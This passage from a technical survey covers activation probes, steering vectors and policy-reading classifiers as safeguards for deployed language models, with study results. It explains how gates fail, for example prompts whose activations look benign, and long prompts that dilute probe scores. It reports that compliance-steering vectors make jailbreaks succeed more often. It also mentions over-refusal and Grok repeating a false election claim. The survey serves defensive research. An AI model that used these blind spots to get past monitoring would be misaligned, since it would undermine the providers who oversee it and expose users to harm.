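To set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. This weighting protects most users from false alarms but allows more errors for people who work in security.

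A system combining the two classifiers used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent only the uncertain 8% or so in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide, and cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash.

Any gate could miss a harmful request in a long prompt. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request may barely change the result. For example, if ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe of this type missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. The probe they selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It would score the example 5, and it missed 3% of the attacks in the tests. They trained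 it entirely on short prompts, which matters in an emergency because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

Both companies use their probes to block requests or trigger further checks, and neither reports using them to switch on a steering vector. Anthropic suggests that future research could build classifier signals into how a model generates its answer. The production results are good evidence that a provider can read activations for every user with little extra compute, but they provide no evidence about steering at that scale.

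### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A security engineer who analyses a malicious program and a criminal who wants to spread it may use nearly the same words. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had modified two of the models to refuse less. For each model, Schwarz subtracted the average activation for 100 ordinary harmless requests from the average for 100 harmful ones and used the result as a probe. Schwarz then set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests.

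On XSTest, the probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

Few XSTest questions are about truly dangerous subjects. One is about how to kill a Python process. A gate can do well on such questions and still block people who work on the subject it guards. Security specialists made this complaint about Claude Fable 5.

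Changing the type of probe didn't solve the problem. Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same broad data. They flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Changing the training data helped much more. On the three models tested, classifiers trained on matched pairs were wrong about 4% to 11% of the time on pairs held out from training. This suggests that the activations contain the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests, but that a probe trained on broad examples mostly detects the topic. Simple classifiers given only the words of the requests also did poorly when trained on broad data and tested on matched pairs.

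Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz alone labelled them, so the exact rates may not carry over to real traffic. A provider building a gate for a new jailbreak should still write a legitimate request on the same topic for each harmful example, and hold out some of these pairs to set and test the threshold. A probe can't detect information that isn't in the text, so if two users send the same request and only one has permission to test the system it targets, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified account.

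### Blind spots

A gate can also fail because an attack looks harmless at the point where the gate measures it. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, states this as a corollary about gates that compare an activation with a benign reference. The reference R might be the average direction of harmless activations or the set of directions they use. The gate steers only when the match is poor:

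steer if align(h, R) < τ

If an attacker finds a prompt whose activation matches R closely enough to meet the threshold τ, the gate stays closed, no matter how harmful the answer will be. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the activation continues to match.

In November 2026, Mitra withdrew the paper's experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code, but the corollary is theoretical and doesn't depend on them. It is true almost by definition, but its practical importance depends on whether attackers can write prompts that both match the reference and produce harmful answers. The paper's own evidence that they can was among the withdrawn results. Some support comes from activation studies by Liu and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues, in which successful jailbreaks often looked less harmful than they were.

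The corollary applies most directly to AlphaSteer. If a malicious activation lies entirely within the directions that harmless requests use, Ph is zero, so the push λΔh is also zero, whatever value of λ the provider chooses. In the three-number example, a malicious activation of (1, 1, 0) would get no push. Keeping more directions in P would catch more attacks but also disturb more harmless requests.

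Mitra also applies the argument to conditional steering and describes its gate as a comparison with a benign reference, but Lee and colleagues derive their condition vector from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The weakness is still much the same. Any prompt that scores on the wrong side of the threshold avoids steering, and the method checks only once, before the answer begins.

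As a remedy, Mitra proposes monitoring the model's state while it writes. This works only if the activations stop looking harmless at some point during the answer, as Liu and colleagues observed in many jailbreaks, or if the later check looks for signs of harm instead of comparing with the same reference. A provider could keep the low-compute gate on the prompt and add a check on the answer, so that an attacker would have to find a prompt that gets past both. The provider could build the second check from different examples and preferably have it use the text as well as the activations, since Anthropic found that its probes and its external classifier each caught things the other missed.

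## Responding to false claims and changed policies

Steering suits jailbreaks partly because the provider wants much the same answer to every such request, a refusal. False claims and policy changes need more varied corrections. If the museum's assistant invents details about exhibits, the provider will want to make it more truthful in general. If it keeps telling visitors that the museum closes on Mondays, which was true until last month, the provider has to correct a single claim. If the museum decides that small children may now have hints about the treasure hunt, the assistant's facts are still right, but the provider has to change the rule about what it may reveal.

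### Making a model more truthful in general

Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention (ITI), an early method of steering models towards truthful answers, in 2023. ITI works on attention heads. The attention part of a layer contains several heads side by side, and each produces its own short list of numbers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes the method in four stages:

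1. The provider runs questions with correct and incorrect answers through the model and records every head's output at the last token.
2. It trains a small probe on each head to tell the two groups apart, then selects the heads whose probes do best.
3. For each selected head, it computes a difference in means, correct minus incorrect.
4. While the model answers a user, the software adds this direction to the output of each selected head.

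For a head with output a, this gives

a' = a + ασv

where v is the direction scaled to a length of 1 and σ is the spread of that head's outputs, so heads that vary more get a larger push. Because it needs trained probes, ITI is a borderline case of a training-free change.

The usual test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can score well on truth by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so researchers also measure how many answers are informative. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ITI raised the share of true answers from Llama 2 7B from 94% to 96% but lowered the share of informative ones from 63% to 55%.

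Wang and colleagues suspect that truthful answers form several groups in an attention head's activations, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals. If so, a single direction pushes the model towards whichever group it produces most easily. Their method, IDEEA, sorts the activations for true answers into two to six clusters and those for false answers into the same number. It then pairs each true cluster with a false one so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. While the model answers, IDEEA uses the direction that best fits the current activation.

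The table gives the combined score for truth and informativeness, in percent. SEA, an earlier method, keeps the parts of an activation most associated with true answers and removes those most associated with false ones.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
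| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

On average, IDEEA improved the unsteered score by 34%, compared with 17% for SEA and 16% for ITI. About half of IDEEA's gain came from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled. Across the other five, IDEEA gained about 20% and SEA about 21%. Most of IDEEA's gain came from more informative answers, and on Llama 2 the share of true answers fell by almost one percentage point. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a similar gain on Llama 3 8B, about 17%, with more than 96% of answers informative.

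Weng and colleagues tested their FineSteer method on the same questions, using GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were true. On Llama 3 8B, the share of true answers rose from 45% to 50% with ITI and to 62% with FineSteer. BiPO, the trained fixed vector that blocked almost every jailbreak, reached only 49%. Weng and colleagues explain that one direction is enough to produce a refusal, but factual errors have many causes.

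The unsteered Llama 3 8B was rated 89% truthful in one of these studies and 45% in the other. The studies used different judges and prompts, so a provider can't tell from published scores how truthful its own service would become with steering. Even with FineSteer, more than a third of the answers were untrue, and nobody could predict which ones. General truthfulness steering may be a worthwhile improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stop repeating a particular claim.

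### Correcting one false claim

*Detection Without Correction* comes closest to directly testing whether a truthfulness direction can correct specific errors. Steering failed in all seven models, the largest of which had about seven billion parameters. The researchers computed the direction from right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions and tried it at six strengths. They applied it at only one layer and one position, just before the answer began, and steering at more layers or positions might have worked better.

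Steering is also likely to work poorly for correcting a single fact. Averaging over many questions cancels what is particular to each one, so the direction can represent something like "true rather than false" but not the date on which a museum changed its hours. A vector built from that one fact could make the right answer more likely, but it would do so everywhere, including in answers about other museums.

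A method for single facts therefore needs a gate and a more flexible change than a fixed vector. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) proposes one called MEGA, which learns a map from the activations that go with the old fact to those that go with the new one. MEGA applies the map across a range of middle and late layers, but only when a detector classifies the question as about the edited fact. On Llama 2 7B, it produced the new fact in 99% of 120 cases and for 91% of paraphrased questions, and preserved 89% of unrelated facts.

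The edits did worse on questions about what follows from the new fact. In a second set of 120 cases, two kinds of question combined the new fact with another one, and MEGA correctly answered only 7% of the first kind and 25% of the second. Other facts about the same subject stayed intact in only 33% of tests. A model edited this way might say that the museum opens on Mondays but still advise a visitor to avoid a long weekend.

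On the same model, putting the new fact in the prompt with examples worked in every case in the first set, but it preserved only 34% of unrelated facts. The model also almost never kept to the new fact after a follow-up cast doubt on it, whereas with MEGA it nearly always did. Newer models probably use such prompts better than Llama 2 does, but a provider should still test whether a user can persuade the model to return to the old claim.

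The case for supplying text is stronger for facts that change over time. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) built a benchmark from events between January 2024 and October 2025. In one example, Larry Ellison became the world's richest person on 10 September 2025 and Elon Musk regained the title the next day. Anyone who had built a correction into the model on the first day would have had to undo it on the second. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ended in December 2023, answered correctly.

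| Method | Events of 2024–25, one date | Events before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 46% |
| Editing weights (three methods) | 3% to 11% | 11% to 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 35% |
| Plain retrieval | 80% | 11% |
| Chronos | 92% | 50% |

Plain retrieval was the best of the standard methods for new events, but it made answers about the past much worse, apparently because the model relied on recent documents even when the question was about an earlier year. Chronos, the researchers' own method, limits retrieval to the period the question covers, asks the model to recall older events and arranges everything on a timeline. Without the recall step, GPT-4o's accuracy on past events fell from 64% to 6%. None of these tests included steering vectors.

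A correction should therefore give dates and keep the old fact. The correction about the museum could read, "The museum closed on Mondays until 31 October and has opened daily since 1 November." One or two such sentences fit in the system prompt. A long list belongs in a document store, although *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that retrieval roughly doubled the time a model needed for each pass.

Another option is to send users to a source that someone else keeps up to date. On 21 July 2024, within hours of President Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok, the chatbot of the social media platform X, claimed that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. It had not passed in any of them. Five state election officials complained in a letter, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), that the claim had reached millions of people and that Grok had repeated it until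 31 July. They asked X to direct election questions to an official site, as OpenAI already did with ChatGPT, and X did so later that year.

The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) said that X told the office on 21 August that Grok would now direct people who used election-related terms to vote.gov, a federal site. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that the link appeared before Grok's own answer and the change did not seem to affect misleading election images.

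The correction took ten days and the link a month. X has not explained how it built the link, but a list of terms and a fixed sentence would be enough, so engineering probably doesn't explain most of the delay. The link spared X from tracking the rules of fifty states, and an unnecessary link does little harm to someone asking about a school election. But Grok still answered underneath it, so a voter who skipped the link could read a wrong date. Replacing the answer would have prevented that, but Grok would then have refused many questions it could answer correctly.

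### Changing what the system allows

A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, but it never receives the policy itself. If the policy changes, the provider has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, that take the written policy and a message or conversation as input, reason about both and return a classification. OpenAI trained the models for this task in advance, and a provider can then edit the policy without retraining them.

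OpenAI uses a similar internal system, Safety Reasoner, and says it can update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a model with a strict policy, then relaxes the policy as it learns about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing. To limit this use, small classifiers first pick out conversations in sensitive areas such as biology, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

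OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave models several policies at once and counted a response as correct only if the verdict was right for all of them. The larger model was correct 46% of the time, the smaller one 44% and Safety Reasoner 52%. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation does not prove that the classifier applied the new text.

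Policies with exceptions are especially hard for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each conversation broke. When about 16 rules applied independently, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model named exactly the right ones in 38.6% of cases. When exceptions and conditions brought the policy to about 29 rules, its score fell to 2.0%. The score of GPT-5.5, the best model overall in the study but since superseded, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

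This scoring is stricter than scoring a simple decision to allow or block, because a typical conversation broke six rules and missing any one counted as failure. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked about one rule at a time and included the related parts of the policy, the same gpt-oss-safeguard model's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This method requires one query per rule, or about 29 per conversation, so it would be more practical for a provider with a short policy on one topic.

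Editing a policy's text does not always change a classifier's verdict. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rules that a conversation had broken, which made the correct verdict "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. These are small models, but the result suggests that a classifier can keep applying a deleted rule.

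*SingGuard* (2026) addresses the problem in training, by editing rules and relabelling the same examples under the new version. A provider can test its own edits in the same way, by relabelling a fixed set of requests. It should report results separately for the requests whose correct verdict has changed. If an edit changes the correct verdict on 50 of 1,000 requests, a classifier that was perfect before and ignores the edit would still score 95% overall. The provider also has to remeasure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because a sentence meant for one topic may affect others. Finally, it has to check that the result does not depend on the order of the rules.

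Probes can enforce company policies with far less computing. *AASE* (2026) reports scores between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, for probes on three such policies. In the same study, checking a request took 33 milliseconds, compared with 306 for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. But a probe can't take a written policy as input, so changing the rule means relabelling examples, retraining the probe and choosing a new threshold. Probes therefore suit stable policies.

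### The update to Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic took the slower route in the summer of 2026. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As in cybersecurity, blocked questions went to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

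Useful and dangerous work can look the same. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail. It then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

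The update, announced on 7 August, reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 can now answer users' questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and give clinicians more help with their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still lead to a fallback, now to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to give researchers access through a separate programme that verifies who they are.

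The 85% measures only how much less often the classifier intervenes. Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests the classifier caught before and after the change, or how many of the remaining fallbacks affect harmless questions. A classifier that reads the policy would have saved the time spent on data and training, but not the time spent working with experts or checking the result. Given the possible harm, Anthropic also had good reason to want a classifier fast enough to screen everything and trained to resist jailbreaks.

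### One medical policy, option by option

Suppose an assistant has refused all medical questions, and the company now wants it to give general medical information but not dosing advice for individuals. Let d be 1 if a request asks for an amount of medicine, and p be 1 if it concerns a particular person. The assistant should refuse only when both are 1.

| Request | d | p | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
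| How does ibuprofen reduce pain? | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| What adult dose do ibuprofen leaflets usually give? | 1 | 0 | Answer |
| Could my headaches be migraine? | 0 | 1 | Answer in general terms |
| How much ibuprofen can my six-year-old have? | 1 | 1 | Decline and suggest a pharmacist |

A fixed steering vector pushes the model in the same direction on all four requests. Subtracting a refusal vector would make the model more likely to answer the first three, but also the fourth, and would weaken its refusals on unrelated dangerous topics. Adding the vector would make refusal more likely in all of these cases, so a gate has to control when steering applies.

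A probe could supply it. If the activations represent d and p separately, a score of d + p with a threshold of 1.5 classifies all four requests correctly. But the training data must include the middle two rows. A probe trained only on the first and last could learn to detect any mention of a dose and would then block the question about the leaflet, much as Schwarz's probes learned to detect the topic instead of the harm.

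An instruction can state the whole rule, including what the model should do instead of answering. The model can also apply the rule to a conversation in which a parent asks about the adult dose and then adds "and for a child of six?" A separate classifier that reads the policy can make the same judgement, so a disguised request has to get past both the model and the classifier. But if training has taught the main model to avoid medical questions, removing the classifier's block will change little, because a classifier can't make the model answer.

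| Part of the policy | Steering vector | Instruction | Policy-reading classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer general questions | Only by weakening refusal elsewhere too | Yes, unless training prevents it | Can stop blocking them |
| Recognise individual dosing | No, needs a gate | Yes, from the whole conversation | Yes, from the whole conversation |
| Suggest a pharmacist | Not reliably | Yes | Only as a fixed message |
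| Resist disguised requests | Can help, with a good gate | Weakly | Better, as a separate check |
| Make exceptions | No | Yes, if the text states them | Yes, but with more errors |

Writing the policy down also reveals cases it doesn't cover. Someone who has just swallowed twenty tablets should be referred to emergency services rather than a pharmacist, and a nurse may have a good reason to ask about a patient's dose. The company has to decide how to handle these cases before any tool can apply the policy to them, and each added exception makes the policy more like the ones that classifiers struggled to apply in *SafePyramid*.

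The company could add an instruction on the first day and a policy-reading classifier that reviews only medical conversations. Doctors or pharmacists would check a sample of its verdicts, which could later become training data for a faster classifier. A gated refusal vector is worth building only if people still get around the dosing rule despite these measures.

Before release, the company should test general questions and dosing questions separately, because the likely failures differ. If the classifier adapted to the edit only as often as Qwen3-4B did without reasoning, it would still block 72 of 200 general questions that the new policy allows. On the dosing questions, a classifier still following the old policy would appear to succeed because it would block them anyway, so the test set should include many requests that are nearly general, such as a leaflet question followed by a child's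 weight.

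## Testing for side effects before release

A steering vector can shift any behaviour that depends on the activations it changes. For example, a vector meant to make an assistant less cautious about harmless questions can also make jailbreaks succeed more often, even if the model still refuses plainly harmful requests. A provider with only a few hours for testing therefore needs to know which failures the vector is likely to cause.

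### Steering towards refusal and towards compliance

A provider responding to a jailbreak usually steers towards refusal, and the main risk is turning away legitimate users. Relaxing a policy or trying to reduce over-refusal means steering towards compliance, which mainly risks helping attackers. The same vector can steer in either direction, depending on its sign, as in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026).

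Most of the evidence that steering weakens safeguards comes from compliance vectors, or from vectors for apparently unrelated behaviours such as output format, so it doesn't show that a refusal vector makes jailbreaks easier. But a provider may end up steering in both directions. For example, it might add a refusal vector and then, after complaints a few days later, add a vector that makes the model more willing to answer. That second vector needs to be tested against jailbreaks too.

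### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only the behaviour it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, stay intact.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact. A vector against over-refusal should leave the model refusing requests that are really harmful.
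- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays intact under different conditions, especially jailbreaks.

One study measures each side effect as the difference between the steered and unsteered model on the same test. Of the twelve earlier studies and benchmarks it reviewed, most had checked fluency or general performance, two had checked control specificity, and none had checked robust specificity.

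Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four open models with two to eight billion parameters. The steering vectors were meant to make the models answer harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used 256 training examples and included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the models would still refuse harmful requests. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 combinations.

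The table shows scores before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector. The second column gives the share of harmless lookalikes the model answered in the PHTest test set. The last two columns give a safety score based on Llama Guard 2's judgement of the answers. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Model | Harmless lookalikes answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
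|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with harmless requests that look harmful rose by 0.08, and safety on plain harmful requests fell by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Under jailbreaks, safety fell by 0.28, about half its original value. A provider that skipped the jailbreak test would have seen a more helpful model that seemed almost as safe as before. Vectors built without the harmful examples gave similar results. The methods that most reduced over-refusal often lost the most safety under jailbreaks.

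### Why ordinary checks missed the damage

Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves a model's activations for a harmful request much closer to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests therefore does the same for jailbroken harmful ones.

Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above zero. A plain harmful request scores 3, a harmless request that looks harmful scores 0.8, and a jailbroken request scores 0.5. Steering subtracts 1 from every score. The harmless request drops to −0.2 and gets an answer, as intended. The plain harmful request drops to 2, so the model still refuses it. The jailbroken request drops to −0.5, so the model now answers it.

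Researchers chose the steering strength that produced the largest gap between compliance with harmless lookalikes and compliance with plain harmful requests. This method could not reveal the problem either. In the example, subtracting any value between 0.8 and 3 would produce the largest possible gap but still let the jailbreak through. A provider could include jailbreaks when choosing the strength, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks. The provider should therefore use some types of attack only in the final test.

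### Vectors that seem unrelated to safety

Even a vector for output format can weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples to build a vector that made models write valid JSON, a structured data format. The vector worked, but Llama 2 7B then complied with 11.5% of plain harmful requests, up from none. Another vector, which reduced refusals of harmless requests, raised compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3 8B. Both vectors also made automated attacks more successful. The paper's conference version extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, so a provider that steers against false claims needs to test for jailbreaks too.

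Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of the answer, where a refusal would normally begin. An answer that opens with a JSON bracket is already past that point, and the model predicts each later token based on the ones before it.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a geometric cause. They audited contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' averaging method, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors represented traits such as openness and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). Depending on the vector, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plain harmful requests and much larger under two simple jailbreaks.

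A vector's name was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder. The angle between the vector v and the model's refusal direction r was a better predictor. For each model, the researchers fitted a line:

change in attack success per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

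Here cos is cosine similarity, and γ₀ and γ₁ are constants for the model. In the five models larger than three billion parameters, this line explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one of the jailbreaks. For Qwen 2.5 32B, γ₁ was about −193, so the line predicts that a vector whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction is 0.1 lower than another's will raise attack success by about 19 percentage points more per unit of strength. For Llama 2 7B, γ₁ was only about −37. Within the Qwen family, the effect grew with model size, so a test on a small model could badly underestimate the risk for a larger one.

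A steering vector aligned with the refusal direction also sharply increased false refusals of harmless requests, and one that pointed the opposite way reduced them.

But overlap with the refusal direction can't explain everything. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random direction rarely has a cosine similarity above 0.03 with the refusal direction. Yet according to the paper's conference version, random steering raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1% and 13%, and steering with features for harmless concepts was about as dangerous. The steering vectors were about as long as the activations themselves, so weaker steering may carry less risk.

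A provider can compute the cosine similarity in seconds and reject a vector that clearly opposes refusal, but a value near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe. The provider also needs to test the vector on a broad set of harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues found that even the most dangerous feature made the model comply with fewer than half of 100 requests, and that success on one request was a poor predictor of success on another.

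### Effects that spread between behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using 17 datasets that cover seven areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning and moral judgement. They call these unintended effects entanglement and summarise them as

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the area being steered. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but E is about 7.

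Researchers tested five steering methods on three models with two to eight billion parameters. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, but sycophancy and other social behaviours changed much more, as did moral and political judgements. A provider that checked only mathematics and general knowledge would have missed most of the side effects. Steering against one kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts a text it was given, made Gemma 2 2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B's more right-leaning. Llama also became partly jailbroken and far more openly biased, despite a gate meant to limit the steering.

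The harmfulness experiments steered models towards answering harmful requests. They therefore provide little evidence about how a refusal vector would affect the other areas.

Siu and colleagues also tested a quick safeguard, discarding candidate vectors that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled, although steering was sometimes more effective. Conditional steering recovered much of that effectiveness with fewer side effects, except for bias. The bias questions probably resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition for steering was met too often.

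A provider could map these effects before an emergency. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds a matrix in which each row is a behaviour to steer and each column is one of 67 behaviours that might change. Each entry gives the rate at which the column's behaviour changes as steering gets stronger. With such a matrix for its own model, a provider could first test the behaviours with the largest entries in the row for the behaviour it plans to steer.

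### Uneven effects and damaged text

Steering can also backfire on some requests even when it helps on average. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effects of steering vectors varied widely between inputs and sometimes went the wrong way. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) cites this result among the method's known limitations. Suppose steering lowers the chance of a harmful answer by 40 percentage points on 80% of requests and raises it by 20 points on the rest. The average is a 28-point reduction, but one request in five has become more dangerous. The provider should therefore compare results request by request.

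The pairs used to build the vector can provide an early warning that steering may be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. The provider already has these differences, so comparing them takes almost no extra time.

Braun and colleagues used steering vectors to change the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty or toxicity of summaries written by 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. At high strengths, quality declined in two stages. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as positive events missing from the source when the vector pushed towards positive sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector.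 The first stage is more dangerous because the text still reads well, so a test that looks only for broken text would miss it. To catch it, someone has to compare a sample of answers with their sources.

Prompting hardly affected text quality, and in the larger models it gave about as much control as steering. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality. Larger models also wrote coherent text at steering strengths that damaged the text of smaller ones. But Li and colleagues found larger safety effects in larger models, so fluent answers from a large model are weak evidence that a steering vector is safe.

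Incoherent answers can distort the safety tests as well. Korznikov and colleagues counted them as safe, which is reasonable when measuring harm, but a provider using the same rule could mistake a broken model for a well-defended one. Li and colleagues avoided this by putting incomprehensible answers in a separate category.

Problems can also build up over a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3 8B towards particular concepts for 20 turns. With an averaged vector, the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself, compared with a fall from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. These vectors added topics rather than causing refusals, so the figures may not apply to a jailbreak defence, but single-question tests would have missed the decline.

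*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a way to automate longer tests. An unsteered copy of the model plays the user and talks to the steered copy. Software then counts repeated short word sequences and sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. Both counts rise as a conversation grows, even without steering, so the provider also has to run unsteered conversations for comparison.

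### Methods that limit side effects

Several methods try to remove the harmful part of a vector before using it. Li and colleagues subtract its projection on the refusal direction, much as Arditi and colleagues did with activations. If the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0) and a vector for a friendlier tone is (−0.5, 2, 1), the corrected vector is (0, 2, 1). It no longer pushes directly against refusal, and its other components are unchanged. In Li and colleagues' tests with jailbreaks, the correction typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, one jailbreak's success rate shifted by an average of 17.4 percentage points instead of 20.6. The researchers suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. The correction is for vectors with another purpose, since applying it to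 a refusal vector would remove the component meant to affect refusal.

Partial orthogonalisation, one of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested, addresses over-refusal in a similar way. It computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second. On plain harmful requests, safety fell by 0.03 on Llama 3.1 8B and rose slightly on the other three models. Under jailbreaks, it fell by 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B, nearly as much as with simple subtraction, and by 0.09 to 0.12 on the others. The method reduced the damage, but tests on plain requests alone would not have shown how much safety was still lost under jailbreaks.

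Xiong and colleagues added harmful prompts to the data for their compliance vector. In a preliminary study, the new vector resisted plain harmful requests and adaptive attacks better than the original and was still useful for harmless requests. This result is encouraging, but comparing the new vector with the unsteered model would be a fairer test for a provider.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a more general method, which estimates how much each push would disturb the model's other features and looks for one that disturbs them less. Standard steering in effect treats pushes of the same size as equally damaging in every direction. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the paper's measure of damage closely tracked the loss of accuracy on six benchmarks. This supports using the method to protect general ability, but it doesn't show that the method preserves resistance to jailbreaks,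 which collapsed in Goyal and Daumé's tests even though accuracy stayed nearly intact.

Gated methods such as AlphaSteer have performed well against the jailbreaks tested, but they steer towards refusal, so these results don't show that a gate would make a compliance vector safe.

### A test sequence for a short deadline

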